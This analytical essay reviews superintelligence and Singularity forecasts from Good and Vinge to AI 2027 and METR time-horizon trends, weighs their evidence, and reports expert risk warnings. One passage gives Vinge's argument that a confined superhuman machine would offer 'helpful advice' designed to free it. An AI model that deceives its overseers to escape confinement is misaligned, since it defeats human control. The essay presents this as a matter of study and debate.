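# How the public and experts receive forecasts of superintelligence, and how those forecasts compare with earlier technological prophecy

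## What do singularity and superintelligence forecasts claim?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, inventors, novelists and philosophers have predicted that people will build one and that it will transform or end human life, often by a stated year. Some readers treat these predictions as engineering forecasts, while others compare them to religious prophecy or to enthusiasts' unfulfilled promises about earlier technologies.

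People who seem to disagree about a date may only be forecasting different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions of AGI vary, and the years that forecasters give vary with them. Some surveys of AI researchers ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Singularity is a supposed point after which technological change, driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast or too strange to predict. An intelligence explosion is one process that might lead there, in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next one faster or larger. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, usually given as the probability that it arrives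 by a certain year.

### From Good to AI 2027

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

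Good was less sure how an ultraintelligent machine would affect people. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, but a few pages later he acknowledged that it might make the human race redundant. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", though he added that its value could be negative.

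Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, did most to make "Singularity" the common name for the event. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge credited an earlier use of the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part. He thought it might come from AI programs, large computer networks that "wake up", people closely joined to computers, or biological improvements to the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. He also granted that it might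 never happen, and he counted human extinction among the possible results if it did.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered firmer dates. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity would come around 2045, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI timelines. A machine passes the test if it converses so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, and Kurzweil treats a pass as proof of human-level intelligence. His later book, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), keeps the 2045 date. He uses "Singularity" to mean a merger of people with machines, in which people will extend their brains with computing power in the cloud, multiply their intelligence millions of times, and so keep up with a change that they could not grasp with their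 present minds.

Vinge used the word differently. His years refer to the first greater-than-human intelligence of any sort, while Kurzweil's 2045 refers to a later stage, well after machines have matched people. Comparing Vinge's 2030 with Kurzweil's 2045 therefore doesn't show that Kurzweil is the more cautious of the two. People have since used the word even more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the Singularity and that there would be no single tipping point.

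Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had become less specific about when superintelligence might arrive by the time he published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) had made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In the 2014 book, he said only that it seemed somewhat likely to come sometime in the century and that nobody knew for sure. He said in the first chapter that his subject was not "technological acceleration" or exponential growth, and most of the book concerns what happens after superintelligence arrives. He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and asked how the builders of the first superintelligent system could set it up so that people survive. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of his reasoning, summarizes his central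 thesis: an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of one.

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) again gave dates, in finer detail than earlier forecasts. It tells the story, much of it month by month, of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research. The forecast was based partly on growth in AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. In the story, the systems go during 2027 from doing most of an OpenBrain research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. The story has two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote a "race" ending, then a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises. They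 recommended neither and said they aimed to predict accurately.

### Four separate claims

It is easy to hear all this as one story, in which superintelligence arrives soon, in a runaway, and rescues humanity or kills it. The story contains four claims, and each needs an argument of its own:

- Superintelligence is possible.
- It will arrive by a certain date.
- It will arrive through an intelligence explosion.
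- It will save humanity or destroy it.

The claim that superintelligence is possible is separate from any forecast of when it will arrive. Vinge described a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist in something other than living tissue, but they disagreed about how much computing power a brain has, and therefore about when hardware would match it. A minority believed that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of a brain's power, and most expected hardware to draw level in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people usually assume, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if they were right, the Singularity might never come.

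The intelligence explosion is a claim about how superintelligence would arrive. In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but thought it fairly probable that double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, which would then design its own successors. Someone can accept that such a machine is possible and still doubt that progress would accelerate so sharply. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, AI systems could contribute to AI research for decades and surpass human ability only gradually.

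The clearest example of accepting one claim and declining the next comes from inside the movement. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* for the Singularity Institute, which worked to reduce the danger from an intelligence explosion. They expected the explosion, but said that they did not know exactly when it would occur and that it was not their job to predict whether it would go well or badly. It would be wrong to accuse them of predicting the date of a catastrophe, though critics may still have a good case against their claim that an explosion will occur.

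People who agree on the date can also disagree about the outcome. Vinge gave the example of Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines would come soon and that they threatened the existing order, but he held that people could confine them, physically or by rules, and use their results safely. Vinge thought physical confinement hopeless. He wrote that if you were locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine weaker than its unrestrained rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

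Separating the claims also lets a forecaster calculate the probability that all of them are true, by multiplying the probability of each claim given that the earlier ones are true. For example, someone might give 90% to superintelligence being possible, 50% to its arriving by 2050 if it is possible, 50% to an explosion if it arrives by then, and 40% to catastrophe if there is an explosion. The probability of the full sequence is then 9%, which this person would consider quite unlikely but might still find alarming. Their total estimate of catastrophe would be higher, because superintelligence could also cause one if it arrived after 2050 or without an explosion.

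### Forecast and prophecy

Strictly speaking, a forecast is a probability with a stated basis, while a prophecy is a confident announcement of the future that rests on authority or revelation, and prophets don't usually invite others to check it later. Most of the texts from Good onwards fall between the two. Good gave a rough probability and said that his conclusions were mainly his own opinions. Vinge's abstract sounds like prophecy, but in the body of the paper he gave a range of years, named the hardware trend behind it and described what a world without a Singularity would look like. Kurzweil supplied calculations but stated the year without a probability. *AI 2027* reads as a story, with the estimates behind it in supplements. Kokotajlo and colleagues defended its concrete detail by arguing that it lets others judge years later who was right.

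Critics use "prophecy" in two senses, and do not always say which they mean. Some use it descriptively, to compare the forecasts to millenarianism, the belief in an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world, which can be religious or secular. Others use it as an insult, like "rapture of the nerds", to imply that the reasons behind the forecasts can be ignored. The insult often comes with a debunking explanation, an account of why people would believe a claim whether or not it is true, such as that they are afraid of dying. Admirers use similar language. On the jacket of Kurzweil's 2024 book, Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, calls him "the greatest oracle of our digital age". Calling a forecast prophecy does not show whether it will come true.

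A person's median forecast is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median is the middle answer when all its members' answers are put in order. Surveys report group medians for AI researchers, the public and superforecasters, people whose predictions in forecasting tournaments have been unusually accurate.

A forecast's median year can differ from its most likely year, and this has caused confusion about *AI 2027*. A note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median had been 2030 for a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineers do, but faster and more cheaply. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to arrival before 2027, 15% to 2027 itself, 13% to 2028 and 12% to 2029,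 and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. The forecaster also sees a 75% chance that 2027 will end without the event, so its absence by then would not count much against the forecast.

A reference class is a set of similar past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one, and the base rate is the share of those cases that turned out a given way. If 3 of 20 comparable predictions came true on time, the base rate is 15%. Taking the outside view means judging a claim by how similar claims have fared, while taking the inside view means judging it by its own evidence and reasoning. Vinge took an inside view in 1993 when he based his thirty-year forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In the next sentence he cited a simple outside view, the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been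 making claims like this for the last thirty years. Vinge did not dispute the remark, but he named calendar years so that his deadline would stay fixed as time passed.

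## What evidence stands behind each forecast?

Vinge extrapolated the years he named from a trend in computer hardware. Good had no data, only a conditional argument about machines that design better machines. Later forecasters had far more data, but most of their difficulties arise in drawing conclusions from it.

### Good's machine that designs machines

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine, but his premises do not establish this. In the philosopher David Thorstad's formulation, the hypothesis requires rapid acceleration as well as self-improvement. Good gave a reason to expect self-improvement but not acceleration, which depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last.

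A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that human designers have an ability of 1 and build a machine with an ability of 2, that each machine then gets the same length of time to design its successor, and that a designer with twice the ability does twice as much work in that time. If the work needed rises in proportion to the ability aimed at, the machines have abilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which is an explosion. If the work needed rises with the square of the ability, twice the work produces only 1.41 times the ability. The machines then have abilities of 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, never passing 4, so there is no explosion even though every machine is better than its designer, as Good expected.

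The technologist Ramez Naam has argued that designing minds is probably more like the second case, or worse. One reply is that software can be copied. If every new machine also ran in twice as many copies as the one before, and the copies could divide the work, the explosion would still happen under the square rule. But twice as many copies need twice as much computing power, and somebody has to manufacture the chips. The argument therefore depends on how hard AI research is and how quickly its inputs can grow, neither of which Good measured.

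Good had even less evidence for his date. He thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. He offered a "subassembly theory" of memory and meaning, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons work together as units. At best, a theory like this suggests how such a machine might work, but it gives no rate of progress from which to calculate a year.

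### Comparing computers with brains

Besides the hardware trend, Vinge gave the number of possible routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence. He listed four, but said that three of them depend largely on better hardware. If hardware stalled, all three would suffer, leaving only the biological improvement of the brain. The number of routes would be a good reason for confidence if they were independent, since several could fail and one still succeed.

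Vinge acknowledged that a fast computer is not necessarily an intelligent one. He expected the software to be hard to write, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. This is a problem for his method of extrapolating from hardware, because hardware trends measure speed, not intelligence.

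Vinge also wrote that if the Singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Processor clock speeds did stop climbing quickly in the middle of that decade, but computing power per dollar kept growing as manufacturers put more processors on each chip. His forecast passed this test, but the test covered only the hardware part of it.

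Vinge cited Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, for both the hardware trend and the comparison with the brain. Moravec later gave a detailed version of the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, the patch of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it better than most of the brain. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot-vision programs need about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so a computer needs about 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS) to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

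Moravec's estimate depends heavily on the multiplication by 100,000, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers will find equally efficient ways to imitate it. The result allows only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate one. His figure is for programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Such programs existed for detecting edges, but nobody had written them for planning or conversation.

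Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which Moravec found plausible. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so a brain estimate ten times higher would have fit just as well with an efficiency of 1/300.

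To get a date, Moravec asked when a computer this powerful would cost about $1,000, since nobody would tie up a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do a person's work. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He concluded that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s. A rough check gives similar years. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that high-end desktop machines had reached about 1,000 MIPS by the end of the 1990s. They needed to become 100,000 times faster, which takes just under 17 doublings. They would get there in about 2016 if each doubling took a year, 2024 if it took 18 months, and 2033 if it took two years.

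Because computing power grows exponentially, even a tenfold mistake about the brain changes such dates relatively little. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled an earlier estimate of 10 trillion operations per second, scaled up from the retina by neuron count, which had led him to predict a sufficiently powerful $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. His later estimate, 100 million MIPS, is ten times higher, but that adds only about 3.3 doublings. Much larger errors would still matter. The minority at Vinge's 1992 workshop suspected that hardware was short by a factor of ten billion, which is about 33 doublings, or 33 to 66 years at one to two years each.

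Moravec tried to show that intelligence follows hardware. He noted that robots needed 1 MIPS to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex patches of grey, and 100 MIPS to follow roads. At about 10,000 MIPS, in his words, "the data fades". His estimate for the brain is 10,000 times higher than that, and all of his evidence comes from fairly narrow skills. He expected cheap hardware in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he put machines that rival human intelligence some decades later, at 2050.

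Some of his reasoning has held up. He expected learning to replace hand-written programs as computers grew faster, and described large computers "at the factory" that would process training data and copy the results into many smaller machines. Companies now train language models in much this way. This supports his view that more computing power makes new methods practical, but it does not show how much is enough.

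### Kurzweil's law and its critics

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on the logarithmic scale he used, but his line curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing.

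His explanation was feedback. Suppose that computing speed rises with what engineers know about building computers, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to the speed of their computers. If knowledge is *W*, then d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, and *W* grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, then *k* rises over time and growth becomes faster than exponential. The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that each unit of computing keeps adding the same amount of useful knowledge. Good needed the same assumption about returns.

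Kurzweil then estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. His curve reaches that capacity for $1,000 in about 2023, and the capacity of all human brains together for the same price in about 2049. From 2000 onwards, the curve also counts the calculations used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, so the projection does not measure quite the same thing as the historical points. He estimated that including them brings the dates forward by about six years.

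Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, as scanners improved exponentially and, by 2030, robots the size of blood cells mapped the brain from inside its capillaries. The best-documented part of his forecast, the price of computing, therefore covers only the hardware. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an account of Kurzweil's forecasts, describes him as claiming that the law proves the Singularity inevitable, but data on 49 computers could not prove that, however well they fit the curve.

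Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade. This is harder to check, because progress has no agreed unit. His 2005 book supported the claim with lists of major turning points, from the early universe to the internet, in which the gaps grow shorter towards the present. The physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis, who had compiled the data, was unhappy with how Kurzweil used it. Modis (2006) explained in *The Singularity Myth* that he had collected fourteen lists, but two were not independent of the rest, because he had supplied the dates for one and guessed all of the other. Kurzweil added Modis's average of thirteen of the lists and presented the total as fifteen independent sources. People who list turning points also tend to remember more of the recent ones, which would make history appear to accelerate even if it had not.

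Modis's main objection was to exponential curves in general. He held that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gave the standard formula:

*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−α(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the midpoint and α sets how steeply the curve rises. The rate of growth depends on both how much growth has happened and how much remains, so growth is slow at the start, fastest in the middle and slow again near the ceiling.

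Kurzweil had already accepted that any particular technology follows an S-curve, and he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019. But he thought a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. Computing had kept getting cheaper as vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, and no final limit within this century. Modis answered that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

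They agreed that there is a ceiling but disagreed about how far away it is, and the early part of a curve is not enough to determine that. Long before the midpoint, Modis's formula is almost the same as *M*e^(α(*t* − *t*₀)). If you double the ceiling *M* and move the midpoint later by one doubling time, the value of this expression does not change. The same early data therefore fit both a low ceiling in the near future and a very high one much later.

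Modis also tried to locate the ceiling by another method. Kurzweil had called the point where growth begins to look explosive the "knee" of the curve. Modis looked for the knee in world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip, and found it at between 3% and 28% of the ceiling. From this he inferred that no trend could grow by more than a factor of 100 after its knee. He estimated that supercomputers would level off below 10²⁵ operations per second, whereas Kurzweil had forecast 10⁵⁰ and beyond. Yet Modis complained that an exponential curve has no knee and that its apparent position depends on the scale of the graph. He put the knee for world population at 28% of the ceiling if the population explosion began around 1950, and at 8% if it began in the seventeenth century. Because observers choose the knee by eye, his rule cannot place the ceiling for computing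 with any precision.

Modis's own forecasts show the danger of fitting an S-curve, because he put the ceiling on internet use much too low. He argued that the rush to the internet had ended, with users in the United States already at their ceiling of 72% of the population. He expected the share outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, though he allowed for more growth once poorer countries had built the infrastructure. More than nine in ten Americans now use the internet, as do well over half of the world's people.

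Modis claimed one success in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update two decades after his original forecast. He noted that an exponential trend would have produced three great milestones by then, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His S-curve put the next one at around 2033. It is hard to give him much credit for this, because somebody has to decide what counts as a milestone, and another observer might have chosen the smartphone or deep learning.

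Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, objected to Kurzweil's account of software rather than to the curves. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that reaching human-level AI by 2045 would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a way to create something equivalent from scratch. He thought all three unlikely in the time available. He argued that brain science advances irregularly and is slowed by a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists understand, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. In his view, a good brain scan would not solve this problem, because a working model also requires knowledge of how the parts behave.

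Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as its wiring looks, since the genome that specifies it is fairly small. Moravec had similarly argued that humans have about 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome, so much of the brain must consist of regular structures that learning then shapes. This fairly answers the claim that scientists would have to understand each connection separately. But even a design with a short description can be very hard to work out, and neither man showed how long it would take.

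AI Impacts judged that Allen had not given enough support for anyone to evaluate his claims about speed, because he offered no measure of progress in brain science or AI. That seems right. His case has also weakened in one respect since 2011, although his 2045 deadline is still nineteen years away. The large language models that now write software and prove theorems came from the third route, creation from scratch, which he had thought unlikely to succeed by then, and their developers did not wait for a detailed science of the brain.

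### Time horizons and AI 2027

Today's forecasters can measure something closer to what they want to predict. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then has AI systems attempt them. For each system, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people need. The system's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The system itself may finish much sooner.

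METR found that the horizon had been growing exponentially. The doubling time is about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but only 89 days for models since 2024, and other recent estimates are close to four months. A horizon of 16 hours would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours (log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4). That would take about 10 months at 89 days per doubling, 13 to 14 months at four months, and 22 months at 196 days.

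None of these dates is a forecast of superintelligence. A system that could do month-long tasks would only match what people already do, and it would fail on half of them. In METR's first report, in 2025, the leading model had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. If that ratio still held, reaching a one-month horizon at 80% success would take another two doublings, and an employer might reasonably want better than 80%.

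The tasks are also mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Much professional work is less tidy. A manager may not know what she wants until she sees a draft, and a scientist may have to wait weeks for an experiment. The horizon for software might keep doubling while the horizon for other work lags far behind.

Even the starting point is uncertain, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the true horizon were 8 hours, the working month would be one doubling further away, and if it were 32 hours, one doubling closer. The choice of trend matters more, because using the 196-day rate instead of the 89-day rate moves the forecast a year later, and the data do not show which rate will hold. The faster rate fits recent systems better, but it is based on fewer years of data, from a period when companies were increasing their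 spending very quickly.

*AI 2027* used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first extended METR's time-horizon trend to the length of task the forecasters thought such a system would need to handle, then allowed for the difference between test tasks and real engineering work. The second estimated when AI systems would reach the top of a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each skill the tests leave out, such as working in a very large body of code. The forecasters had to set the size of these additions by judgement.

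Some versions of the first method used a curve steeper than an exponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 40 months in total, so the projected horizon becomes infinite by that point, whatever its starting length. The forecasters chose this shape because they reasoned that a system able to do everything a person can do, over any length of time, would have no finite horizon, so the curve must steepen before then. That may be true, but no one can tell from a few years of data on shorter tasks when the steepening begins. The choice of curve accounted for much of the difference between early and late forecast dates.

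For the period after the superhuman coder, the forecasters had no trend to extend. They estimated how long human researchers would take to get from each stage to the next without AI assistance, then divided that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the work. They used a factor of about five for a superhuman coder and much larger factors for more capable systems. Ten years of human research would take two years at a factor of five, but four years at half that factor. Nobody has observed a superhuman coder at work, so the factors were informed guesses. The rapid events in the second half of the story depend far more on these guesses than on METR's measurements.

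The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since revised its dates and still used METR's time-horizon measurements in its 2026 updates. A new measurement can therefore change the group's forecast for coding, but it provides much less evidence about what happens after that.

### Are AI systems speeding up AI research?

The forecasts lack a measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research. The leading laboratories publish figures on how much of their research and engineering their own models do, such as the share of new code that a model wrote. These figures bear more directly on an intelligence explosion than Kurzweil's chart of computers did, because they come from the work that would have to accelerate, but it is easy to read too much into them.

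Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and a model makes this part ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 64, with 4 days for the code and 60 for everything else. The model has written nearly all the code, but the research is only 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.67. The rest of the project includes choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean. A self-sustaining loop would have to speed up these parts as well.

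A count of how often a model leads a piece of work has the same difficulty. Someone has to decide what leading means, and the laboratory may have given the model the projects that suited it best. The company making the count also has an interest in the result, although outsiders with access to its records could examine its method.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is evidence against the idea that a self-sustaining explosion is already under way, and it comes from a company that would be among the first to notice one. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A 50% speedup in research would fall short of a doubling but would still make later systems arrive sooner. Naam returned to the subject the same month and argued that the predicted explosion was not visible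 in the evidence.

An acceleration could also begin late. If models can do most of a research project but people still have to do one slow step, progress will look ordinary until models can do that step too. This is a good reason to keep measuring, but forecasters should not treat every year without an explosion as a sign that one is close, because then no result could count against the forecast.

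### The case for slow progress

Predictions of slow progress rest on trends and analogies too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made one of the best-known cases in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treated progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organizations as separate processes. A new method can appear suddenly, but a hospital or a bank has to test it, train its staff, satisfy its regulators and often reorganize its work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the economic effects of AI to take decades as well.

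This argument is strong for hospitals and banks but weaker against an intelligence explosion, in which the first organization to adopt a new model would be the laboratory that built it. An AI company can use a model in its own research the day training finishes, without having to persuade any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need another reason to think that research will stay slow. They suggested that AI systems must learn many things from experience in the real world, where trials take time and can do harm. Nobody has measured how much AI research depends on that kind of learning. Narayanan and Kapoor did make a testable prediction, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

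The philosopher Toby Ord has focused on how much AI progress costs. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error is roughly inversely proportional to the twentieth root of the computing power used to train it. Halving the error would therefore take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. Companies have increased their spending enormously, and Ord points out that they cannot keep multiplying it for long before it becomes a large part of the economy. If recent progress came mainly from spending, it should slow when spending growth slows.

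Ord's premise about spending is hard to dispute, but the relationship between prediction error and usefulness is less clear. The error is an average over every word in a body of text, and a small fall in the average can include the difference between a program that works and one that does not. Developers also find ways to get the same result with less computing power, so the cost of a given ability falls over time. The argument that expensive scaling means slow progress assumes that these savings will not make up for slower growth in spending. Whether they will is an open question, and so is whether funding will continue, as those who extend METR's curve assume.

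Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He argues that they learn mostly from text and so lack a good model of the physical world, which a young child picks up by watching and touching things. He has also argued that their errors accumulate, because a model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, an answer of 100 pieces has a 37% chance of staying on course (0.99¹⁰⁰), and an answer of 1,000 pieces has almost none.

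The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. People constantly make mistakes in long projects but finish them by checking their work, and current systems can also run tests and correct their own work. METR's results count heavily against this part of LeCun's case, since the horizon could not have grown from minutes to many hours if small errors always ruined long tasks. The results are weaker evidence against his point about the physical world, because METR's tasks are mostly software. Even if he is right about that, it would only show that developers need another method or an addition to language models. His point includes no estimate of how long that would take, so it cannot by itself support a distant date.

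| Forecast or argument | Data | Inference | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: intelligence explosion | None | A machine better at everything is better at designing machines | Assumes that improvements do not become too hard to find |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence by 2030 | Steady improvement of hardware | Hardware will match and then exceed the brain | A fast computer need not be an intelligent one |
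| Moravec: brain-scale hardware in the 2020s | Robot vision, the retina, the price of computing | Scale up from the retina and extend the price trend | One small tissue stands in for the whole brain |
| Kurzweil: Singularity in 2045 | Speed per $1,000 of 49 machines; lists of milestones | Acceleration in computing is part of a general law | From cheap computing to the software of intelligence |
| Modis: no Singularity this century | Population, oil, transistors, internet use | Exponential growth turns into S-curves | Early data cannot locate the ceiling |
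| Allen: no human-level AI by 2045 | Examples of irregular progress in brain science | The software will take too long | No measured rate of progress; underrated building AI from scratch |
| Extension of METR's trend: month-long tasks in 10 to 22 months | AI success on tasks timed with skilled people | The horizon keeps doubling at a past rate | From half of a set of software tasks to work in general |
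| *AI 2027*: rapid progress to superintelligence | METR's horizons, research-engineering tests | A superhuman coder greatly speeds up AI research | Speed-up factors for systems that nobody has observed |
| Laboratories' measures of AI-led research | Internal counts of work done by models | More work by AI means faster progress | A large share of the work can bring a small gain in pace |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: decades of gradual change | Past adoption of technologies such as electricity | AI will spread at a similar speed | A laboratory can adopt its own models at once |
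| Ord: slower progress as scaling grows costly | How error falls with computing power | Progress slows when spending can no longer multiply | Error is a poor guide to usefulness, and efficiency improves |
| LeCun: language models will not reach human level | Their dependence on text and their errors | They need a different design | Systems can correct errors; gives no time for finding a new design |

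## What do experts think of the forecasts?

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted an issue to the Singularity, with an essay by Vinge and opinions from well-known scientists and technologists. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in the Singularity. He said that being able to picture a future does not make it likely or even possible, and gave jet packs and domed cities as examples. He added that processing power alone does not solve problems, which Vinge and Kurzweil had already conceded. Gordon Moore, whose observation about transistor counts lay behind many of the forecasts, expected the Singularity never to happen, though he said he didn't know why he felt that way.

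### From dismissal to joint warnings

In 2023 many prominent AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement asking the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) names Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, among the signatories. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. The statement gave no probability or date, so even a person who thought the chance of extinction was 1%, and a century away, could consistently have signed it.

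In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of development. In September, several researchers gave estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, as the mathematician Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

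Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed joint argument the same month, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. They argue that AI could compress years of progress into months through better software alone, without new chip factories.

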